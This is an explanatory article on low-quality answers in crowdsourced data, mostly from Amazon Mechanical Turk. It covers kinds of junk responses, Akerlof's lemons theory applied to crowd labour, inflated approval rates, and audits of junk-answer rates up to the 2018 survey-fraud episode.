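# Low-Quality Responses in Crowdsourced Data: How Common They Are, Why Good Workers Leave, and What Filtering Can Repair

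## What crowd work is and what counts as a low-quality response

Crowd work is paid work that a company or researcher splits into small tasks and offers online to anyone who wants to do them. Crowd workers earn a fixed sum for each task, often a few cents. They answer surveys, label images, and write transcripts and other short texts. Some responses are low-quality because they are empty, copied, random or written by a chatbot. Since at least 2008, researchers have tried to work out how common such responses are, where they come from and whether anyone can remove them afterwards.

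*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the research, distinguishes marketplaces from contests, where workers compete for a prize, and from auctions, where they bid for a job. In a marketplace, the requester, who posts the tasks and pays for them, typically needs many answers to simple questions. Most of the evidence on bad answers comes from one marketplace, Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which opened in 2005. Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) points out that this was not a recent count, and Amazon did not say how many workers were still active.

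Amazon closed MTurk to new customers on 30 July 2026 and shut it down on 30 September. Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) gave requesters until 30 October to approve or reject the last submissions. Amazon said only that the decision followed "an assessment". Nothing in its notice suggests that poor data was the reason, although press reports of the closure also mention research on workers who used chatbots. Krista Pawloski, a worker and an organiser with the advocacy group Turkopticon, described a long decline in which Amazon put fewer resources into the platform and many workers moved to its rivals.

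The work has moved to other firms. The Next Web names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific as companies that now recruit people to train AI models, and The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* names Scale AI and Surge AI as vendors that AI labs tend to rely on. Several of these firms pick and vet their workers, whereas MTurk by default let any active worker take any task. Findings about MTurk may therefore not hold for these firms.

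### One task, from posting to payment

In an invented case from MTurk's later years, a researcher had 200 local news articles. She wanted twenty people to read each one, rate how well written it was from 1 to 7, and say in two sentences how the writer could improve it. She posted each article as a separate Human Intelligence Task, or HIT. Amazon advised requesters to break their projects into these self-contained units. A job of sorting 10,000 images, for example, became 10,000 HITs, and hundreds of people could work through them at once.

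She set the reward at 50 cents an answer. According to Amazon's *Pricing*, the company added a fee of 20% of the reward, and another 20% for any HIT to be completed by ten or more workers. Each answer therefore cost her 70 cents and each article $14, of which the workers received $10.

She could also choose who was allowed to take the task. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* lists the usual filters: the worker's location, the number of tasks they had completed, a "Masters" status that Amazon awarded to workers with a long record of good work, and the approval rate. The approval rate was the share of a worker's past submissions that requesters had accepted, and it was the main public signal of quality on MTurk. Amazon's guide describes it as if it counted only work for the requester who set the filter, while CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers recruit online participants, describes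 it as how often requesters in general approve the worker. Until a worker had submitted 100 answers, the system showed a rate of 100%, because a single rejection would otherwise have moved the figure too much. A newcomer who had submitted forty sloppy answers therefore passed a 95% filter unless the requester also required a minimum number of approved tasks.

Workers chose tasks from a list that showed the reward for each. Some did this for spare change, while others depended on the income. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes coming to the site in 2015, when an illness forced her to work from home, and treating it as a full-time job. When a worker accepted the news task, a timer started, and the worker typed the answers and pressed submit. Workers who changed their minds could return the task without harming their rating. The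 requester saw a string of characters instead of a worker's name, but according to Amazon's *FAQs*, she would receive the worker's name and email address if the worker wrote to her through the site.

She then had up to 30 days to approve or reject each submission, and if she did nothing, the system approved it automatically. The worker was paid on approval, and she could add a bonus. Rejection left the worker unpaid and lowered their approval rate.

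Amazon's own pages did not quite agree on when rejection was fair. The *FAQs* told workers that a requester might reject an answer she believed to be wrong. *Approving and rejecting work* told requesters to reject only people who were clearly making no effort, and called it inappropriate to penalise a worker for misreading the instructions. Under Amazon's Participation Agreement, which every user accepted, the company was not a party to the deal, took no responsibility for screening requesters or workers, and had no duty to resolve disputes. The agreement required "good cause" for a rejection, but it also gave the requester ownership of the work as soon as the worker performed it, even if she later rejected it and did not pay.

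The requester saw twenty ratings and twenty comments, but she never saw anyone read an article. The "market for lemons" argument is that if requesters cannot tell careful work from careless work, pay settles near the value of careless work and careful workers go elsewhere.

### What the answers are for

Social scientists and designers use crowd workers as survey respondents and as subjects in experiments. Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) did this early on in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, paying workers 5 cents for each rating of a Wikipedia article and comparing the ratings with those of experienced Wikipedia administrators.

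The other large use of crowd work is labelling data for machine learning. A program that recognises pedestrians in photographs, for example, learns from thousands of photographs in which people have marked the pedestrians. These marks are called labels, and errors in them are called label noise. The errors may be random or biased in one direction.

A newer product is preference data, which workers produce by reading two AI answers to the same question and picking the better one. An AI company uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any output a score meant to match what people would prefer. The company then trains a second model, the chatbot, to produce outputs that score highly. Each worker's choice affects the chatbot only through the reward model, and by then nobody is looking at individual answers.

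Bad answers are harder to detect in some of these uses than in others. If one worker labels whether a photograph contains a pedestrian, a second worker can check the label. Kittur and colleagues judged MTurk best suited to tasks like this, which have a real answer, because someone asked for an opinion can type nonsense, finish sooner and earn more per hour, with little risk that anyone will notice. Preference data is closer to opinion, because two attentive people can choose different answers without either being wrong.

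### Kinds of low-quality response

A low-quality response is a submission that carries little or no information about the question asked, whatever the cause. This definition is narrower than the usual one in the field. Daniel and colleagues define quality as the extent to which output meets or exceeds the requester's expectations, so a sincere opinion that surprises the requester might count as poor.

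The table lists seven kinds of low-quality response, each with an invented example from the news task above. In these examples, the article is about a town's plan to close its library, and the researcher has added a few questions about the workers themselves.

| Kind | What the worker does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantically empty | Fills the box with text that has no content | "ok nice" |
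| Non-constructive | Writes something intelligible that does not answer the question | "I enjoyed this article very much." |
| Copied | Pastes an earlier answer of their own, or text from the web | "Needs a better headline", under every one of the 200 articles that the worker rated; or the opening lines of an encyclopedia entry on libraries |
| Random clicking | Picks ratings without reading | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 or 1, 7, 1, 7, 1 |
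| Insincere | Reads the question and gives an answer they do not believe | "I visited this library 400 times last week." |
| False identity | Answers as someone they are not | A worker abroad claims to live in Ohio to get into a study of Ohio residents |
| AI-written | Gives the task to a chatbot and submits what comes back | "The article would benefit from a wider range of stakeholder perspectives." |

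The first three headings follow Kittur and colleagues, who found all three problems in workers' comments on Wikipedia articles. One worker recommended "More pictures to break up the text" for every article they rated. Each comment would pass as a reasonable suggestion on its own, so a requester who reviews answers one at a time will miss the repetition.

*Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024) divides random clicking into three habits: favouring one answer, repeating a fixed pattern such as yes, no, yes, no, and guessing afresh each time. Workers with these habits are spammers in the statistical sense, meaning that their answers do not depend on the content of the task. According to the same paper, a spammer's sequence of answers can closely resemble an honest one when the tasks arrive in random order. If half the photographs contain a pedestrian and they appear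 in random order, a careful worker's yeses and noes look much like a series of coin flips.

The last two kinds in the table fit the definition less well, because the answer itself may be good. The man who falsely claims to live in Ohio may have read every word, in which case his comment on the prose is useful, though his view of Ohio's libraries is worthless to a study of Ohioans. A chatbot may label the colour of a car correctly, and a requester who only wants the colour loses little. But if she wants to know what a person thought of an article, a chatbot's comment is no use to her. Whatever the task, Amazon's rules for MTurk required workers to give accurate information and forbade them to let automated methods replace their own judgement.

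### Honest error and honest disagreement

Suppose nineteen of the twenty workers rate the library article at 6 and one rates it at 2. That worker may have clicked at random. She may have read the article carefully but thought 1 was the highest rating. Or she may live in the town and have meant the 2, because she knows the reporter got the library's budget wrong. The researcher's spreadsheet would show the same 2 in all three cases.

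The difference matters because the second and third answers carry information. If six workers out of twenty reverse the scale, the instructions are probably at fault, and the researcher can rewrite them. If the town's residents give the article lower ratings and nobody else does, that may be the most interesting result in the study. Amazon recommended giving the same task to several workers both to check quality and to find biases in subjective questions. Repeating a task this way shows that workers disagree, but not why.

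Mistaking honest workers for spammers also makes them less willing to take part again, according to *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers* (2019). The paper argues that this mistake is easy to make because workers differ widely in expertise and requesters decide subjectively who counts as a spammer. Amazon similarly told requesters that most workers guarded their approval rating zealously and avoided requesters they thought unfair.

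### Prevention and filtering

Requesters can prevent bad answers, through task design and worker screening, or deal with them after they arrive. Kittur and colleagues, for example, redesigned their task after a first round produced many useless comments. Workers now had to count the article's references, images and sections and supply four to six keywords before rating anything. Anyone could verify the counts, and the keywords were hard to invent without reading the article, so a convincing fake took about as much work as an honest answer. Workers could also tell from the questions that someone would check their answers. Far fewer useless comments came in, but the redesign changed several things at once, so the comparison cannot show which change made the difference.

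Requesters often screen workers with gold questions, which are tasks with known answers that they mix in with other tasks to measure each worker's accuracy. Amazon's tutorial *Create a qualification requirement that workers have achieved at least 80% accuracy* showed requesters how to post a batch of gold questions, score each worker on them and limit the real work to those who scored at least 80%.

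Attention checks, which are common in surveys, are cruder than gold questions. They are items with an instructed or obvious answer, such as "Select 'strongly disagree' for this statement", meant to catch people who are not reading. A careful worker can fail a gold question because it is hard, whereas failing an attention check more likely means the worker skipped the text. Passing an attention check shows only that the worker read that line.

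Post-hoc filtering means removing or down-weighting responses or workers after the data are collected. The researcher with the news articles might drop everyone who missed an attention check, or keep all twenty ratings and give less weight to workers who did badly on gold questions. Neither method can supply the answers that a more careful person would have given.

Filtering, which decides whether an answer enters the analysis, is also separate from rejection, which decides whether the worker gets paid, although the two often rest on the same evidence. A requester on MTurk who paid everybody and then deleted the bad answers got a cleaner file and avoided complaints. But she did not lower the approval rates of the workers who had sent those answers, so they still got through when the next requester required a 95% approval rate.

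## The theory of how good workers are driven out

When requesters approve bad answers along with good ones, the next requester cannot tell careful workers from careless ones. Long before crowd work existed, George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) set out a theory of such markets, using the example of used cars. An owner learns from driving a car whether it is good or bad (a "lemon"), but a buyer cannot tell by looking. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, and buyers will pay only what an average used car is worth to them. Owners of good cars find this too little and keep them, while owners of lemons are happy to sell. As good cars leave the market, average quality drops and the price falls again.

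Akerlof compared this to Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives out good, but he noted that both parties to a payment can presumably recognise bad money, whereas only the seller knows that a car is bad. He also pointed out that when buyers judge sellers by a group average, most of the reward for good quality goes to the group. On MTurk, a careful answer slightly improved requesters' opinion of workers in general, which benefited everyone on the site, including spammers.

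### A worked example for labour

Suppose an hour of a good worker's time is worth $9 to a requester, and the worker could earn $6 an hour elsewhere. An hour of a bad worker's time is worth $1, and that worker could earn $0.50 an hour elsewhere. If requesters could tell the two apart, they would hire both, at different wages.

In this example, an hour of work is worth $9 to a requester if the worker is good and $1 if the worker is bad. Good workers can earn $6 an hour elsewhere, and bad workers can earn $0.50. Requesters cannot tell the two apart, and half the hours on offer come from good workers, so an average hour is worth $5. Competition between requesters may push pay up to $5, but no requester will knowingly pay more. The good workers leave because they can earn $6 elsewhere. Every hour still on offer is then worth $1, so pay falls to $1, which is enough to keep the bad workers. This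 happens even though nobody has lied or tried to underpay anyone. Each hour that a good worker spends elsewhere wastes $3, the difference between the $9 it was worth to the requester and the $6 it earns.

Whether the market collapses depends on the share of good workers. If they supply a share *g* of the hours, an average hour is worth 9*g* + 1(1 − *g*), or 1 + 8*g* dollars. This reaches $6, the least good workers will accept, when *g* is 62.5%. With 70% good workers, pay can settle at $6.60 and everyone stays, although the good workers are underpaid and the bad ones overpaid. Near the threshold, a small drop in the share of good workers can break the market. At 65% pay is $6.20, but at 60% it is $5.80 and all the good workers leave.

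The relevant figure is the share of submitted work that is careless, which may differ from the share of workers who are careless. If careless workers finish three tasks in the time a careful worker takes to finish one, and there are equal numbers of each, three quarters of the answers will be careless.

The outcome also depends on what good workers could earn elsewhere. If that were $4 instead of $6, they would accept $5 and the market would survive with only half of its hours coming from good workers. Akerlof's argument requires better workers to have better options, at least on average. Some careful MTurk workers had few alternatives, such as Kauffman, who had to work from home. *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (Horton and Chilton, 2010) estimated the lowest hourly wage that MTurk workers would accept for a dull clicking task. The median was $1.38, with a quarter of workers below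 about $0.32 and a quarter above about $2.88. The estimates do not show whether workers who held out for more were also more careful.

A single requester cannot easily solve this problem by paying more. If half the hours on offer come from good workers and she offers $6.50 an hour, both good and bad workers apply, and she gets work worth only $5 an hour on average. If 70% of the hours come from good workers, the same offer earns her a small profit. Higher pay therefore prevents collapse only in markets where good workers supply enough of the hours that collapse was not inevitable.

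Akerlof's paper includes a version in which quality varies continuously, as it does among real workers. In terms of labour, suppose workers could earn anything from nothing to $12 an hour elsewhere, with equal numbers at every level, and an hour of each person's work is worth one and a half times that amount to a requester. At $12 an hour, everybody takes the job. The average worker could earn $6 elsewhere, so an average hour is worth $9, and pay falls to $9. Workers who can earn more than $9 elsewhere then leave. The rest could earn $4.50 on average, so their work is worth $6.75 an hour, and pay falls again. Each round cuts pay by a quarter and removes the best of the remaining workers, until no market is left. Yet each of these workers could have agreed on a wage with a requester who knew their quality.

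Akerlof did not expect most markets to end this way. He argued that guarantees, brand names, restaurant chains and professional licences help buyers judge quality. On MTurk, the right to reject work served roughly as a guarantee, the approval rate was a little like a brand, and Amazon's Masters status resembled a licence. Akerlof also described merchants who profit because they can recognise quality when other buyers cannot. In the example, a firm that knew which workers were good could hire them for just over $6 and receive work worth $9.

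### Employers who know who is good

Panos Ipeirotis, a computer scientist at New York University's business school, applied the lemons argument to MTurk on his blog. His earlier version, as summarised in Giberson's *An Example of Ways Poorly Constructed Markets Can Fail*, stays close to Akerlof. In that version, pay reflects average effort and is too low to keep good workers, and as they leave, quality and pay fall together. His November 2011 model, in *Does lack of reputation help the crowdsourcing industry?*, predicts a different outcome.

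It starts from the number of weak workers needed to replace a strong one on a yes-or-no question. Suppose that *k* workers answer, each is right with probability *q*, and the requester accepts the majority answer. If *k* is odd, the majority is right with probability

P(*q*, *k*) = Σ C(*k*, *i*) · *q*ⁱ · (1 − *q*)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = (*k* + 1)/2 to *i* = *k*.

Here C(*k*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick which *i* of the *k* workers are right. The sum covers every outcome in which more than half of them are right. With three workers who are each right 80% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or 0.512. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, which is better than any one of the three but worse than a single worker who is right 95% of the time. The table gives Ipeirotis's numbers for higher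 targets.

| Accuracy of each worker | Workers needed for 95% | Workers needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7 | 13 |
| 75% | 9 | not given |
| 70% | 15 | 31 |
| 60% | 67 | not given |
| 55% | 269 | not given |

By this measure, one worker with 95% accuracy can replace nine with 75%, and one with 99% can replace thirteen with 80%. Ipeirotis concluded that fair wages should differ in the same proportions. That makes sense for a requester who needs 99% accuracy, but one who is content with 80% has no reason to pay thirteen times as much for 99%.

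He then imagined two employers. One, PanosLabs, has hired on the site for years. At first it could not tell which workers were accurate, so it gave each question to thirteen people at the going rate of $1 an hour each, paying $13 an hour for 99% accuracy. Over time it learned which workers are right 99% of the time. It now offers them $4 an hour and needs only one per question, so its cost falls from $13 an hour to $4.

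RotisLabs arrives later and cannot see who has worked for PanosLabs or what they earned there, so it cannot identify the strong workers. If it pays $1 an hour, it gets the 80%-accurate workers whom PanosLabs did not want, perhaps with a few strong newcomers. It has to hire thirteen people to be sure of 99% accuracy, which costs $13. If it pays $4, some of the strong workers may come, but so will the weak ones, so it still has to hire thirteen people and now pays $52.

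The $52 is a worst case. If half the people who came for $4 an hour were 99% accurate, five workers picked at random would be enough, at a cost of $20. RotisLabs could also ask workers one at a time and stop once seven agreed. This gives the same answer as a majority of thirteen and, if workers are 80% accurate, takes fewer than nine of them on average. In either case, RotisLabs would still pay well above $4. Ipeirotis called the pay rises in his example unrealistic, but argued that even generous ones would be a bargain for the employer.

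In this model, good workers leave the open pool of tasks but stay on MTurk, working for employers who have privately learned how good they are and who pay them more than the general rate, though much less than their work is worth. Ipeirotis called these arrangements "golden cages". A worker who left such an employer would have to start again at the bottom, because the next one would know nothing about their record. Workers therefore bear the cost of proving themselves to each new employer.

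A platform could keep all its good workers while a researcher posting a survey there for the first time reached hardly any of them. An established company could report excellent work from the same site in the same week. Counts of closed worker accounts would not show this decline in the work that newcomers receive.

The majority-vote formula assumes that workers make mistakes independently, which allows their probabilities to be multiplied. Ipeirotis had stated this assumption two months earlier, in a post correcting a calculation on the MTurk blog. According to the blog, when two workers with 68% accuracy agreed, the chance that they were right was only 46%. But 46% (0.68²) is the chance that both workers are right, and they can also agree by both being wrong, which has a chance of about 10% (0.32²). They are therefore right in 46 of the roughly 56 cases in which they agree, or about 82%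 of the time.

In practice, workers may all misread the same ambiguous instruction or copy from the same web page. If 5% of the questions mislead every weak worker in the same way, a majority vote of weak workers can't exceed 95% accuracy, however many the requester hires. A strong worker who answers those questions correctly is then worth more than the table suggests. The formula also assumes that each question has a right answer, so it doesn't directly apply to opinions or to much preference data.

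### Why approval rates told requesters so little

Ipeirotis wrote that MTurk lacked a shared reputation system. MTurk did have workers' approval rates, but *Crowd Guilds* (Whiting, Gamage et al., 2016) described reputation scores on crowdsourcing platforms as "notoriously inflated and uninformative".

The inflation is easy to see in approval records. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2018) used logs, mostly from 2015 and 2016, from 2,676 workers who had installed a browser plug-in. Requesters had approved 99.4% of about a million tasks with a known outcome. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers who used CloudResearch's tools rejected 0.5% of 40 million submissions, and that 49% of those researchers had never rejected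 one. Several of the paper's authors worked for CloudResearch, which offered its own list of vetted workers as the remedy, but the plug-in data came from workers and show a similarly high approval rate.

When the average rejection rate was 0.5%, a worker had to be rejected ten times as often as average to fall below the usual 95% approval filter. If 30% of a worker's submissions were junk and requesters rejected one in twenty of those, the worker would still have an approval rate of 98.5%.

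Requesters had good reasons to approve nearly everything. The researcher with the 200 news articles received 4,000 answers at 50 cents each. Reading them at one a minute would take her about 67 hours. If a tenth were bad and she rejected every bad one, she would save $200, or about $3 per hour of reading. Any requester whose time was worth more than that had reason to approve the whole batch, and many did. Hauser and colleagues add that many ethics boards forbid researchers to withhold payment, that no clear standards exist for an acceptable answer, and that a researcher who rejects work may be refusing to pay someone who did it in good faith.

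Requesters who rejected work could also get a bad review on Turkopticon's website, where workers rated them. *Boomerang* (2019) describes a similar pressure wherever workers and requesters rate each other, with people rounding their ratings up to avoid retaliation, to satisfy a complaint or to let someone keep working.

A requester who honestly rejected work on MTurk mainly helped other requesters and bore the burden herself. *Boomerang* proposes a design meant to give requesters a personal stake in their ratings. Workers get early access to future tasks from requesters who rate them highly, so a requester who overrates a careless worker gets that worker back. Whiting and colleagues instead had workers assess one another, with both sides anonymous. The resulting scores tracked workers' true quality more closely than the signals on existing platforms did. Information that distinguishes good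 workers from bad ones could therefore be collected, but MTurk gave requesters little reason to provide it.

Researchers disagree about how much a requester could still learn from a worker's approval rate. Hauser and colleagues call the approval rating system useless. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, recruited workers in 2024 and found that those with approval rates of at least 95% were practically no better than workers recruited without any restriction. Matherly (2019), using five studies with 1,875 workers, found that ratings were so inflated that only the very top of the scale and status markers distinguished workers, and advised researchers to require a 99% approval rate.

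A stricter filter, however, leaves fewer eligible workers. When Hauser and colleagues required a 99% approval rate and at least 1,000 completed tasks, they found fewer than 3,500 eligible workers in the United States. Masters status did distinguish attentive workers. In Shimoni and Axelrod's experiments, Masters almost never missed an attention check, although the two main comparisons included only 112 of them. Amazon chose Masters through its own statistical monitoring, so this signal did not depend on individual requesters' willingness to reject anyone.

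### Leaving and slacking

A used car has a fixed quality, but a worker can decide how hard to try, so average quality can fall even if nobody leaves. This is called moral hazard, and it happens because the requester cannot observe a worker's effort. In adverse selection, the mix of workers gets worse because the terms suit poor workers better than good ones. Akerlof's insurance example is a case of adverse selection, since healthy people drop their cover as premiums rise and only the sick remain. It would be moral hazard if people took less care of their health once they had cover.

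Paying by the task gives workers an incentive to slack off. A worker who spends six minutes on each 50-cent task earns $5 an hour. If she stops reading and finishes each task in one minute, she earns $30 an hour for as long as requesters keep approving her answers. A careful worker who finds the pay too low can therefore become careless instead of leaving.

The requester's data look the same whether workers have stopped trying or have left, but the remedies differ. A bonus for accuracy may win back a worker who has stopped trying, but one who has left will never see the offer. Better public information about workers' records would help attract and keep good workers, and might also discourage slacking, since a worker with a good record would have more to lose.

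Horton and Chilton thought that slacking was fairly easy to deter in most crowd work. If the requester can observe the output and it clearly reflects the worker's effort, they argued, she can reject bad work or refuse to hire the worker again. Shirking then becomes a dominated strategy, meaning that another choice would leave the worker better off whatever anyone else does. Workers need only decide whether the job is worth doing, and the requester only has to attract enough of them.

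Careful work pays better than careless work only if the requester rejects careless work often enough. Let *w* be the payment for a task, *c* the cost to the worker of doing it carefully, *s* the lower cost of doing it carelessly, and *d* the chance that the requester rejects careless work. Assume she never rejects careful work. Careful work leaves the worker with *w* − *c*, and careless work with (1 − *d*)*w* − *s* on average, so careful work pays better if *dw* is greater than *c* − *s*. If a task pays 50 cents and takes 30 cents' worth of effort to do well and 5 cents' worth to do badly, the requester has to reject more than half of the careless answers.

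A lower approval rate may also reduce the number of tasks open to the worker in future. If each rejection means $2 of lost future income, a worker caught being careless loses $2.50 instead of 50 cents, and catching just over 10% of careless work is enough to deter it. The larger loss helps to explain why workers worried so much about rejection even though it was rare. But requesters may have caught too little careless work to deter it. Suppose 10% of the submissions in CloudResearch's records were careless, which is within the range that Hauser and colleagues take from earlier studies. Even if every rejected submission was careless, requesters caught only 5% of the careless ones.

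Low rejection rates do not prove that deterrence failed, because requesters seldom have to carry out a threat that works. Hara and colleagues found that workers returned about 13% of the tasks they accepted, and suggest that some workers did so to avoid rejection. Approval rates will be nearly the same whether requesters frighten workers into doing careful work or approve everything unread, so distinguishing the two cases requires measuring the quality of the answers directly.

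Horton and Chilton acknowledged in a footnote that problems arise when requesters do not know "what right looks like" and cannot find out by combining other workers' answers. Their argument therefore fits tasks with checkable answers, such as marking pedestrians in photographs, better than requests for opinions, as in many surveys and much preference data. Even when answers can be checked, requesters must be willing to check them and reject bad work, and the approval records suggest that many were not.

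### What the theory predicts

If crowd work is a market for lemons, better workers should leave sooner than worse ones. Testing this requires a measure of each worker's quality from soon after they joined the platform and a record of when they left. The two versions of the argument differ on what counts as leaving. In the version Giberson summarises, good workers abandon the site, whereas in Ipeirotis's later model they stop taking tasks that are open to everyone but may do more work than ever for employers who know them.

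The quality of answers in the open pool should also fall over time, because each departure lowers the average, and pay falls with it. A decline is weaker evidence for the theory, because quality would also fall if the same workers put in less effort or found a quicter way to fake answers. Stable quality could mean either that enough good workers have stayed, as in the example with 70%, or that they had all left before measurement began.

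Credible information about quality should raise good workers' pay. In the worked example, requesters who could identify a good worker would be willing to pay up to $9 an hour for work that previously earned at most $5, although requesters with the power to set wages might keep much of the difference. Bad workers' pay should fall towards $1. An experiment could test this by publishing verified records for randomly chosen workers and comparing their later earnings with those of equally good workers whose records stayed private.

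Higher pay should attract better applicants. In the worked example, only bad workers come at $1 an hour, while both kinds come at $6.50, and the value of an average hour rises from $1 to $5. The requester still loses money at the higher rate, so the prediction is about the applicants, not her profit. A fair test also has to separate who applies from how hard they work. An experimenter could advertise different rates to different groups, then pay the same higher rate to everyone who accepted. Any remaining difference in quality would come from who had applied. Kingsley, Gray and Suri, in *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets*, note that earlier crowdsourcing research had found quality unresponsive to pay, contrary to economic theory. That finding counts against the lemons account only if the higher rate was enough to attract good workers. In the example,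 a rise from $1 to $3 would attract none, because good workers can already earn $6 elsewhere.

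## Rates of junk answers measured before chatbots

If the lemons theory is right, the answers that any new requester could buy on MTurk should have got worse over time. Approval records can't show whether they did, because requesters approved nearly everything, so researchers had to examine the answers themselves. In audits done before chatbots made text easier to fake, the share of bad answers on MTurk ranged from 2.4% to 97.4%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the tasks and in what each team counted as bad.

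### Two versions of one Wikipedia task

In the first experiment by Kittur and colleagues, 58 workers gave 210 ratings of 14 Wikipedia articles, at 5 cents a rating. For each rating, they scored the article from 1 to 7 on qualities such as accuracy and neutrality, then wrote what would improve it. Of the 210 comments, 102 (48.6%) were empty, non-constructive or copied. Workers finished 64 of the ratings in under a minute, probably too quickly to have read the article. The researchers flagged 123 ratings (58.6%) for a poor comment, a short time or both. The workers' scores correlated at 0.50 with those of experienced Wikipedia administrators, but with only 14 articles, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about 7% of the time.

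Eight workers produced 90 of the 123 flagged ratings, or 73%. Kittur and colleagues concluded that a small group had repeatedly taken advantage of the task, while most people had not. This slightly understates the problem among the other 50 workers. The eight gave at least 90 of the 210 ratings, so the others gave at most 120, of which 33 were flagged. At least 27% of the others' ratings therefore looked suspect.

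The second experiment used the same articles and 5-cent payment but the redesigned task, in which workers had to answer checkable questions before rating each article. The 124 workers gave 277 ratings, and only seven comments (2.5%) were meaningless, incorrect or copied. The share of ratings finished in under a minute fell from 30.5% to 6.5%, and the correlation between workers' and administrators' ratings rose to 0.66.

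Some of the improvement in the comments may come from a change in the question. Workers were first asked to suggest improvements, so "well written" counted as non-constructive. In the second version they were asked to explain their rating, which "well written" partly does. The timings do not depend on anyone's judgement of a comment, but the extra counting made the task longer for everybody.

Even so, the two rates differ almost twentyfold on the same marketplace and at the same pay per task. Hourly pay fell from $2 to about 73 cents, because the median worker spent 90 seconds on the first version and just over four minutes on the second. A bad-answer rate therefore depends on the task as well as on the pool of workers. The redesign may also have changed who took part, since the share of workers who rated eight or more articles fell from 16% to 5%, as one would expect if people looking for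 quick money had gone elsewhere.

### Writing tasks

Workers have more ways to go wrong when they write or edit text. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2015; first published in 2010) describes a word-processor add-in that sent paragraphs to MTurk workers for shortening or proofreading. After dealing with more than 10,000 workers, the researchers proposed a rule of thumb that roughly 30% of the results from open-ended tasks are not good enough to show the person who asked for the edit.

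This failing differs from the empty comments on Wikipedia articles. One worker, given an error-filled paragraph about the novel *Of Mice and Men*, corrected a single letter in "comradeship", the only word that a browser's spellchecker would have underlined. Another replaced one adjective with about ten synonyms and left the sentence ungrammatical. The paper calls the first type the Lazy Turker and the second the Eager Beaver. The second worker had plainly read the text and was trying to help, so the 30% includes bad work by people who made an effort.

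In the paper's proofreading test, workers earned 4 to 8 cents per step. Of the 62 different corrections they suggested, 28 (45%) were ungrammatical. That percentage probably overstates the share of workers who gave bad answers, because it counts each distinct suggestion once. If four people propose the same correct wording and two others make different mistakes, two of the three distinct suggestions are wrong, but only two of the six workers made a mistake.

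Counting by person can instead raise the rate. In *Exploring response patterns to open-ended items as indicators of data quality*, a University of British Columbia thesis, Webster (2023) reanalysed the answers of 343 people recruited on MTurk to four open-ended questions and found that 86% of them had given at least one low-quality answer. The faults included vagueness, irrelevance, language errors, plagiarism and wording that matched other participants' answers.

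Each person answered four questions, and 86% gave at least one poor answer. If every answer had the same independent chance of being poor, a rate of 39% per answer would produce that figure (1 − 0.61⁴ ≈ 0.86). This rate is closer to the 30% rule than 86% is, although poor answers probably cluster in the same people, in which case the rate per answer would be higher. Excluding everyone who gave even one poor answer left 14% of the sample, while two more tolerant rules left between 40% and 44%.

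### Hidden locations and improbable lives

In the summer of 2018, many researchers noticed nonsense in their MTurk surveys and suspected bots, programs that fill in forms automatically. Gureckis (2021), in *Mechanical Turk*, recalls the episode as the "bot panic". Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, found few signs of bots, but they found many people taking surveys meant for Americans while in other countries or through virtual private servers, rented remote computers that hide a user's location.

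The team first checked its own 38 earlier studies, which had nearly 25,000 respondents. For every study, it had requested US workers with approval rates of at least 95%. The team looked up each respondent's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and gives a rough location. In the summer and autumn of 2018, about 20% of respondents had a foreign address or one that belonged to a private server. The figure had already passed 15% in April 2015, and a few foreign addresses appeared as early as 2013.

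A suspicious address is weak evidence of a bad answer, since Americans travel and some hide their location for privacy. Kennedy and colleagues therefore ran two new surveys with quality checks. The first, on 22 August 2018, paid 75 cents, and 576 people finished it. The team counted respondents as low-quality if they failed any of five checks:

- their age did not fit the birth year they had given
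- they named a place that does not exist
- they could not pick out their own town from a list
- they could not say what the survey had asked them to do
- they left a closing comment that was unintelligible, irrelevant or not in English.

Only 39 people (6.8%) failed any of these checks. Among the 96 people with suspicious addresses, 24% of private-server users and 32% of the other foreign respondents failed, compared with 2.8% of people whose addresses looked ordinary. Still, about 70 of the 96 passed every check. Counting suspicious addresses instead of bad answers would raise this survey's junk rate from 6.8% to 16.7%.

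The second survey, in September 2018, paid $2 and dropped an earlier requirement that workers had completed at least 100 tasks. About 26% of its 1,440 respondents had suspicious addresses. Only 51.9% of respondents passed both attention checks, as did 58.7% of those with ordinary addresses. The survey ended early for the 241 who failed both. Of the people who stayed, 15.6% failed at least one of the five original checks. The second survey paid more and got worse data, but its task was different and its entry rule was looser, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of pay.

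Three political scientists did a similar audit at almost the same time and repeated it two years later. On 17 August 2018 they collected 2,000 responses to a ten-minute survey that paid 60 cents, again from US workers with 95% approval. About 20% had IP addresses that were foreign, duplicated, missing or blacklisted. The 20% figure is approximate, because Kennedy and colleagues tested the same blacklist service and found that it flagged some ordinary home connections and missed some private servers.

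The political scientists also asked about unlikely traits, such as having a gang member in the family, having an artificial limb, being blind, being deaf, or sleeping more than ten hours a night or fewer than four. Roughly 6% of respondents claimed two or more of these, and the team classed them as probable "trolls", people who give joke answers. Together with the respondents who had suspicious addresses, they made up an untrustworthy share of about 25% of the sample.

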